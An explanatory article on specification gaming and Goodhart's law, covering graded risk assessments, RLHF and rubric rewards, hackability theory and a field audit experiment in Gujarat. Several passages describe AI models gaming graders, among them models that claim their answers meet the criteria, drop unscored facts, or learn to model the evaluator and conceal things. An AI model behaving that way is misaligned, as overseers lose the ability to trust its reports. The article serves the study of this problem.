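# Metric gaming and specification gaming in AI-written documents scored by human reviewers

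## What it means for a document to game its score

Writers game a document's score when they raise the mark a reviewer gives it without improving the qualities the reviewer cares about. People have long done this with reports for auditors and inspectors. AI models can do it too, because their developers train them on scores from human raters or from another AI model using a checklist.

In a hypothetical furniture workshop, the spray booth's extractor fan has failed, and solvent vapour builds up over every shift. The site's safety officer writes a risk assessment, which a reviewer at head office marks against five items: the hazard, the people at risk, the control measure, the person responsible for it, and the date of the next review. In the first draft, the officer writes only that the fan is broken and the two sprayers get headaches. This covers two of the five items, so the reviewer sends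 it back. In the second draft, the officer describes the vapour build-up in technical terms, lists staff by role, gives exhaust ventilation as the booth's official control, names the site manager as the person responsible, and schedules a review for March. The reviewer ticks all five items. The fan is still broken, but the officer has removed the only sentence from which head office could have learned this, because it earned no marks.

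Training AI models against lists of criteria can lead to a similar kind of gaming. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote during this training that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question called for.

### Why the reviewer has only the document

Risk assessments, like safety cases and audit reports, let someone far from a system make a decision about it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator of a reactor or a railway writes one to persuade a regulator. An audit report gives an auditor's opinion on whether an organisation's accounts or procedures meet a stated standard, for shareholders, funders or ministries who cannot go through the books themselves.

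Reviewers often rely on documents because inspection is impractical or would reveal little. A reviewer may have two days to cover forty sites. Some systems do not yet exist when the safety case is due, and in those that do, the failures at issue may be so rare that a visit would not reveal them. The documents have usually been written or edited by people who want approval. A dangerous machine can have complete documentation. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one of them caught fire and crashed in 2006. *The Tyranny of Transparency*, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (2000), describes a milder version in British universities, where audit seems to test academics' performance while "everyone knows" that it tests how amenable they are to auditing.

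### Target, reviewer score and training proxy

The *target* is the outcome the review is meant to secure, which in the workshop is air that does not harm the sprayers. The *reviewer score* is the mark or approval that a human reviewer gives. When an AI model writes the document, there is also a *training proxy*, the automatic reward that developers use during training in place of the reviewer score or the target. They need it because training requires scores for a very large number of drafts, and neither human review nor air sampling can produce them fast enough.

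A reviewer's score may miss the target because the list leaves out something that matters or because the reviewer misjudges what is on the page. A deeper difficulty is that the same page can fit many states of the world. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes scoring as a lossy compression in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same number. An assessment of a booth with a working fan could match the officer's second draft word for word. Reading more closely would not help a reviewer tell the two apart, so somebody would have to go and look at the fan. One measure of the damage is the false-approval rate, the share of wrong or unsafe documents that reviewers approve.

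A training proxy's score can differ from a reviewer's because the proxy only imitates a reviewer. The proxy is often a *grader*, an AI model that scores documents, and graders make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. On the science answers, GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap grader, gave credit that the majority refused in 19.8% of its judgements, and refused credit that the majority gave in 4.4%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. Every grader in the comparison erred more often by giving credit than by refusing it, and a model in training can exploit that kind of error. The three-model panel can also be wrong, although its members agree with human graders about as well as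 human graders agree with one another.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish grader mistakes from faults in the list of criteria, and the two need different repairs. A better grader will catch a draft that names no control measure, but it won't fix a list that has no item for the state of the fan. Then the grader and the human reviewer both approve the draft, so a developer who compares their verdicts finds perfect agreement and no sign of trouble.

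### Specification gaming, Goodhart's law and surrogation

This behaviour is generally called *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined, in a post of that name from the AI laboratory DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and warn that the problem becomes more serious as algorithms improve, because better ones find intricate loopholes that weaker ones miss. They also concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate loopholes from inventive answers.

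When this happens in training, researchers also call it *reward hacking*, though they sometimes use that term more narrowly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses it for a model that learns to cater to its grader's preferences, and detects it by comparing that grader's marks with a stronger grader's. This comparison would not detect a draft that satisfied both graders but left the fan broken. *Metric gaming* is the same behaviour in people or organisations whose superiors, funders or regulators judge them on a metric.

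The idea predates AI writing. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any stable pattern in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was talking about monetary policy, where central banks had picked the measure of the money supply that best tracked inflation and begun using it to guide their decisions. The relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures they had picked. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, evidently Goodhart's own, which a blog reposted without an author's name. The writer calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line", and Radix UK's *Big data*, an opinion piece, quotes Goodhart saying much the same in an interview.

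Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to page 308 of her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was restating the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

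The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and added that it will also distort the process it was meant to monitor. In the workshop, high marks stop predicting safe booths, as Goodhart described. The process is distorted too, because the officer now writes worse assessments, having learned to leave out the plain sentence about the fan.

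The officer can do all this without seeing the difference between the list and the hazard. *Surrogation* is the tendency to lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat the measure as the thing itself, as when a manager comes to believe that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term. In their studies, managers acted as though the measures were the strategy, even when maximising a measure worked against the strategy. Incentive pay made this worse, but the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, so it is hard to explain as greed alone. A safety officer who made this mistake would send off the second draft in good conscience, believing the risk was under control because the assessment was complete.

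### Gaming, error, neglect and fraud

Besides gaming, a document can depart from the facts through error, neglect or fraud. An officer who misreads the vapour meter and reports clean air has made an honest error. One who copies last year's form without visiting the booth is guilty of neglect, having worked on neither the hazard nor the score. One who knowingly reports a repair that never took place commits fraud. The second draft in the workshop contains no false statement, so it is not fraud. It games the score because the effort went into rewriting the five items and none went into the booth. Radix UK draws the same line between gaming and fraud when it says that frontline staff learn how to make the numbers look better, "not necessarily how to fake it".

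The boundary is not always clear. Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana, USA, that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the contractors argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that one test.

When reviewers can't tell what the writer intended, the pattern of faults offers some evidence. Honest errors can appear anywhere, including places where they lower the score. Neglect tends to leave gaps that a checklist catches. A gamed document does well on the checklist items, and its weaknesses are concentrated in whatever the checklist omits, so its score should drop if the reviewer changes the checklist without notice.

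### How a model comes to train on approval

Human ratings reach a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a number $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

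Equal numbers therefore mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. From here on the human raters can step aside. The first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Formally, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference model, usually the version from which training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that reference, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

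This expression does not include the target. Human judgement enters through a sample of comparisons, so whatever swayed the raters also affects $r$. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and formatting as examples. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge. The mathematics stays the same, but $r$ then reflects the judge's blind spots instead of the raters'.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which the raters themselves were mistaken. A simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera. The raters saw only the camera's view, in which the hand seemed to be holding the object. Someone who reviews a safety case without access to the system is in much the same position.

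For open-ended writing, recent work often replaces the single number with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no items. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote the rubrics as well: for each prompt it turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 items and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A grader then goes through the draft and records for each criterion $k$ a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if not. With $w_k$ for the weights, Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

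$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a draft earns their weight by avoiding them.

Suppose the head-office list gave weights of 3 to the hazard, 2 to the people at risk, 3 to the control, and 1 each to the responsible person and the review date. The officer's first draft would score 5/10, or 0.5, and the second 1.0. If a model produced both drafts in training, it would move towards the second. Adding an item for a working extractor would not fix the problem. The grader has only the text and would credit a sentence stating that the extractor works, so the revised rubric would reward a false statement instead of only an omission.

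*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a weakness of adding up verdicts. When a grader scores criteria independently, a draft can get credit for an item even if it failed that item's prerequisite. For example, a draft can earn a point for naming the person in charge of a control even if it doesn't describe a control that could work.

### Gaming without intent

Neither procedure requires the model to know that it is gaming its score, to have any idea of the reviewer, or to want to mislead. Suppose one draft among several happens to omit the awkward sentence about the fan, and the grader scores it higher. The algorithm then makes similar drafts slightly more likely. After many rounds, the model habitually leaves such sentences out.

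Even a system that seems too simple to have motives can game its score. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a small simulated cleaning task, whose only reward was a proxy signal, learned without help two distinct ways to game it.

A model can also game a score without training on the particular task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of classic safety tests into text and gave them to language models that had not practised on them. The models earned high visible reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so good conduct was no more reliable a guide to intent than bad conduct. A user's request can also be a faulty specification. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt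 as a lossy version of what the user means, and counts an answer that follows the prompt to the letter but goes against that meaning as the same failure. A safety officer who asks a model for an assessment covering five items, and forgets to mention the fan, may well get the second draft on the first attempt.

Gaming can also be more deliberate. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a capable model to represent the evaluator separately from the task, and that this can lead to concealment and strategic non-compliance. That would be much closer to what people mean by intent. The finished document might read the same whether or not the gaming was deliberate, so telling the difference takes evidence from the model's training or reasoning.

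## What theory predicts when a document's score is rewarded

The safety officer's hours are limited, so time spent rewording the assessment leaves less time for getting the fan repaired. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this kind of choice. A principal (here head office) relies on an agent (the officer) who divides effort among several tasks, and the principal can pay only for results it can measure. Pay therefore affects which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work.

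Their main example is a scheme that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the critics are right. Call the tested skills task 1 and the untestable ones task 2. The best rate of pay for task 1 has the same sign as

$$B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

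where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, $C_{22}$ is how steeply the cost of extra effort on task 2 rises as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how much work on task 1 adds to that cost. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*: more drilling makes it harder to teach anything else. With a large enough $C_{12}$, the best bonus for test scores is zero or even negative. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are *complements*, and paying for the measured task also helps the unmeasured one.

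Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result when a client can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to spend that effort however the client asks, but with any bonus for punctuality, the contractor stops spending any of it on care. They think this explains why completion bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and rare in home remodelling. The pattern fits, but they were explaining facts they already knew.

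The economist George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that when a performance measure differs from what the principal wants, contracts based on it generally fail to give the best possible incentives, even to an agent who is indifferent to risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described performance measures by two properties. Risk comes from noise, as when an assessment's mark depends on which reviewer picks it up. Distortion is a mismatch between the work that raises the measure and the work that benefits the principal. Training reviewers to mark consistently would reduce risk but not distortion.

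### One author, two kinds of effort

Suppose the author of a risk assessment puts effort $a$ into reducing the risk and $b$ into presentation. The score is $0.4a+0.6b$, and the real benefit is $a$. The author willingly supplies a total effort $e=a+b$ of one unit, but effort beyond that lowers the author's utility by $(e-1)^2/2$.

An unrewarded author who is told to reduce the risk sets $a=1$ and $b=0$. The score is 0.4 and the benefit is 1.

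Head office now pays the author one unit for each point of the score. A unit of effort earns 0.6 in presentation and 0.4 in risk reduction, and it costs the author the same in either, so the author puts all of it into presentation. The author adds effort until its marginal cost, $e-1$, equals the 0.6 it earns. That gives $e=1.6$, a score of 0.96 and a benefit of zero. The author works 60% harder than before, and the score more than doubles.

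Cutting the reward leaves the benefit at zero, because at any positive rate, effort on presentation still brings more reward than effort on risk reduction. Swapping the weights, so that risk reduction gets 0.6, moves all the effort there, and the same score of 0.96 then comes with a benefit of 1.6. But a reviewer can put weight on risk reduction only if it is visible in the document. Kleinberg and Raghavan have worked out when a scorer can choose weights that direct effort well. Another option is to hide the criteria.

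The collapse to zero depends on the two efforts being perfect substitutes. To see how much, replace the cost with

$$C(a,b)=\frac{(a-1)^2+b^2}{2}+c\,(a-1)\,b$$

where $c$ is the extent to which one kind of effort makes the other more costly. With $c=1$ this is the original cost, and whatever the value of $c$, an unrewarded author told to reduce the risk still gives a score of 0.4 and a benefit of 1. Rewarding the score one for one then gives these results:

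| How the efforts interact | $c$ | Risk effort $a$ (= benefit) | Presentation effort $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.93 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Weak substitutes | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Strong substitutes | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

The score rises above 0.4 in every row, but the benefit rises in three rows and falls in two, switching direction at $c=2/3$. Someone who saw only the scores would call the reward a success in every row and would rank perfect substitutes second best.

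In a real workshop, $c$ depends on how people do the work. If the officer has to take an airflow reading to fill in the form, good paperwork and a working fan go together. If the officer can fill in the form from a desk, paperwork and maintenance compete for the officer's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest. Head office could then pay a clerk by the score without drawing the engineer away from the fan, but this would not ensure that the clerk's account of the booth is true.

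### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A score can also lose its meaning when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy, and note that these often occur together.

The officer's rewriting is *adversarial*, meaning that someone whose goals differ from the reviewer's breaks the link. Sometimes that person already had other goals and exploits the measure. In other cases the reward creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed the snakes.

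The *causal* variant can occur without an adversary. Suppose conscientious managers produce both detailed maintenance logs and safe booths. Head office notices the connection and hires a contractor to write detailed logs for every site. The managers are no more conscientious than before, so a detailed log is no longer evidence that the booth is safe. Head office may have understood the original relationship correctly, but it broke that relationship by acting on the logs directly.

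In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among safety cases of twenty to eighty pages, the longer ones may well be more thorough. If reviewers reward length, they may start receiving nine-hundred-page cases in which nobody can find the serious hazards. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the assumed relationship was always a simplification that was accurate only in the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as especially worrying because the change can come with little or no warning.

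The *regressional* variant comes from noise. A score equals quality plus error, so choosing the highest-scoring document favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid this. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post criticising the four-way scheme, objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition broad enough to include it is very broad. The post also calls the adversarial category too broad to be of much use. Both complaints seem fair, since a noisy score can mislead without any change in how people write. But noise alone produces a gap between score and quality, and the size of that gap is easy to calculate.

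### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a developer has a model write 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Let each draft's score be $U=V+X$, where quality $V$ and scoring error $X$ are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of 16 independent standard normal values averages about 1.77. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $1.77\times\sqrt{2}\approx 2.50$. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the expected quality is about 1.25.

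Selection still helps, because a draft picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. But anyone who took the winning score at face value would think the draft twice as good as it is. With 4 drafts, the expected score is 1.46 and the expected quality is 0.73. With 1,000 drafts, they are 4.58 and 2.29, so the gap between score and quality grows even as quality rises. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here is to halve every score. Halving corrects the estimate but leaves the drafts in the same order, so the same draft wins.

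All this depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when they are more common. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, and when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is enormous. Imagine that a few odd phrasings make a grader award absurdly high marks. Among enough drafts, the winner will be one that contains such a phrasing, and its quality will be nothing special. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a heavier tail than quality does, then

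$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[V\mid X+V\ge t\right]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the bar $t$ rises, the documents that clear it become no better on average than unselected ones. But if the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the documents that pass grows without bound.

The "catastrophe" of the title is a return to average quality, so the selection neither helps nor harms. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies.

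Heavy tails also defeat the penalty that developers use in RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point. A model can behave as before almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an extremely high reward. Kwa and colleagues show that its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The rewards looked roughly normal in most of these tests and ambiguous in one. A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences found only modest rewards, on text that a language model would almost never produce. These results are mildly reassuring, but only about two fairly small models. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the optimistic theorems assume that error is independent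 of quality, which they think is false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without that assumption.

A rubric score that runs from 0 to 1 cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the catastrophe. But once many drafts score 1.0, the rubric can no longer rank them.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

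It would be useful to have a proxy that never leads anyone astray, however hard they optimise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how often one exists. They compare *policies*, a policy being a rule that fixes how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

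$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

That is, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes things worse in truth.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, meaning no combination of rooms earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, since cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward. A proxy can therefore leave something out and still be safe, but it is hard to tell by looking which omissions are harmless.

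Under the main theorem, such safe omissions disappear once the system can adjust its action probabilities freely. On any set of policies that contains an open region, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use weights that point in different directions, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, because that set also contains an open region.

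Skalse and colleagues reach a more favorable result for finite sets of policies, proving that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers their main theorem as a special case of a more general result, but finds that the finite version needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case. Even with that correction, the finite result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a reviewer can't use it to conclude that an existing checklist is unhackable.

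The theorem covers only simplified environments with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't show how large the harm would be or how likely training is to find it, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover. In the table of efforts above, the author can always choose between $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1.6)$. The second has the higher score and the lower benefit, so the score is hackable in all five rows, but rewarding it still does good in three of them.

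*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses a definition closer to what a reviewer would care about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. If the unrewarded author is the base, only the two rows where the benefit falls below 1 would count as reward hacking, and the best of 16 noisy drafts would not.

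Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before relying on it. For documents, that validation would have to include something other than the score.

### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

The models so far concern one score and one author or training run. In "You get what you measure", the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the same problem could spread through a whole society.

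1. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily and soon. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Trial and error alone won't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through vast numbers of strategies for the measurable goal.
3. People will use proxies for what they care about, and under enough optimisation the proxies will come apart from it. A police force judged on complaints and reported feelings of safety, for example, may eventually suppress complaints and hide its failures.
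4. For a while, people can notice such problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As systems become more complex, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it over to trial and error as well, with its own easily measured objective.
5. In the end, powerful optimisation for measurable goals shapes society's course more than human intentions do, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

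The results above lend some support to the third step, at least where substitution is strong or errors have heavy tails. They provide much less evidence about the fourth, on which the pessimistic conclusion depends. If reviewers can keep repairing their checklists faster than authors learn to exploit them, the drift stays small. Christiano concedes that repairs will work for a time but doesn't estimate how long.

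*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* objects by citing a historical precedent, though it does not claim to be decisive. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. Dantzig had given a powerful new optimiser a bad specification, but he noticed and did something else. The precedent is most reassuring about failures that are obvious in the output, as the vinegar was. It is less reassuring about an assessment that leaves out a broken fan, because that assessment looks just like a good one.

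The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that Christiano's fears do not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. These are the losses and extra payments that arise when people hire agents whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that this literature studies situations very different from those Christiano had in mind. Its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the principal, the person who hires the agent, and their conclusions are sensitive to small changes in assumptions.

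That reply also calls for care in applying Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI training. A language model doesn't divide limited time between tasks or take pride in its work. The nearest equivalent of effort is the direction in which training changes the model, and training will favour polish over correctness if polish raises the reward more easily. This resembles the officer's choice, but nobody derived it from the multitask model, so only training experiments can show how close the resemblance is.

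### What the theory predicts one should see

Once a document's score is rewarded, separate measurements of its quality should diverge from the score, though neither has to fall at first. In the regressional case, quality improves more slowly than the score. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to average, and with strong substitutes, it falls below where it began.

The gap should also grow with the amount of optimisation, whether that means more drafts to choose from, longer training or higher stakes for the author. Skalse and colleagues sketch a typical course in which proxy and true reward first rise together, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Training experiments have since measured such curves.

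Finally, effort should move towards whatever the score counts. In the worked example, effort on presentation rose from 0 to 1.6 and effort on risk reduction fell from 1 to 0. This shift helps distinguish gaming from noise, since picking the luckiest of 16 drafts doesn't change how anyone writes. If the unscored qualities improve as well, the two kinds of effort are probably complements, and rewarding the score may do some good.

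## Field studies of audits, targets and checklists in human work

Checking whether a score still reflects its target requires measuring the target separately, which most workplaces don't do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers sent independent technicians to repeat pollution readings at factories that auditors had recently visited.

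### The Gujarat audit experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and entered the readings in a standard report.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices also suggested this. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors can't have been taking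 all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system had four components:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The plant chooses its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
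| Pay | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Back-checks | Almost no oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Accuracy incentives | None | In year two, pay depends on how closely readings match the back-checks |

In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system. The researchers did not warn the auditors about these visits or pass the results to the board.

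Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulates (fine dust and droplets in smoke), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Since 44% of readings were over the limit in the back-checks, auditors passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed, assuming they rarely reported compliant readings as over the limit.

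The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same arithmetic, auditors now passed about one in seven of the readings that should have failed. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. Extra income alone can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the money on better work at all its plants.

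About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also partly due to a few plants in the usual system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, but those plants had long records of violations and their readings were probably genuine.

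The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the pollution cuts, and many of them apparently remained over the limit. This is consistent with how the board penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they were above ten times the limit. An official who judged the reform by counting compliant readings would have seen almost no improvement in pollution.

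The experiment measured the effect of the whole package but can't separate the effects of its four components. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, flat pay and back-checks together, and all of them got accuracy bonuses in year two. Testing each component separately would have taken many more plants.

Duflo and colleagues point out that some components would probably do little alone. A flat fee doesn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor. Back-checks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency wins the next contract. Random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

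The bonuses started a year later, which provides some separate evidence about their effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, provided nothing else changed at those plants at the same time. The experiment can't rule out another change, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system but the start date of the bonuses wasn't randomized.

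Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Readings that pile up just inside a limit

Few regulators can afford to repeat 20% of all readings. A cheaper method is to check the reported numbers for *bunching*, an unusual pile-up of values just on the passing side of a threshold. Under Gujarat's usual audit system, 73% of reported particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

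The back-checks showed that true emissions didn't bunch as the original readings did. Only 19% of the repeated readings fell in the same band, and the rest were spread widely on both sides. True emissions would have bunched too if plants had saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or if the government had set the limit, perhaps under pressure from industry, at a level most plants could narrowly meet. Neither of these innocent causes therefore explains the pile-up.

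Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up particulate readings. That is strictly fraud rather than gaming, though the two can't be told apart from the distribution of readings alone. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the audits did, perhaps because an auditor could write down a figure just under the limit without taking a sample. The made-up readings therefore hid some good performance as well as a lot of bad. Even under the new system, 39% of audit readings fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

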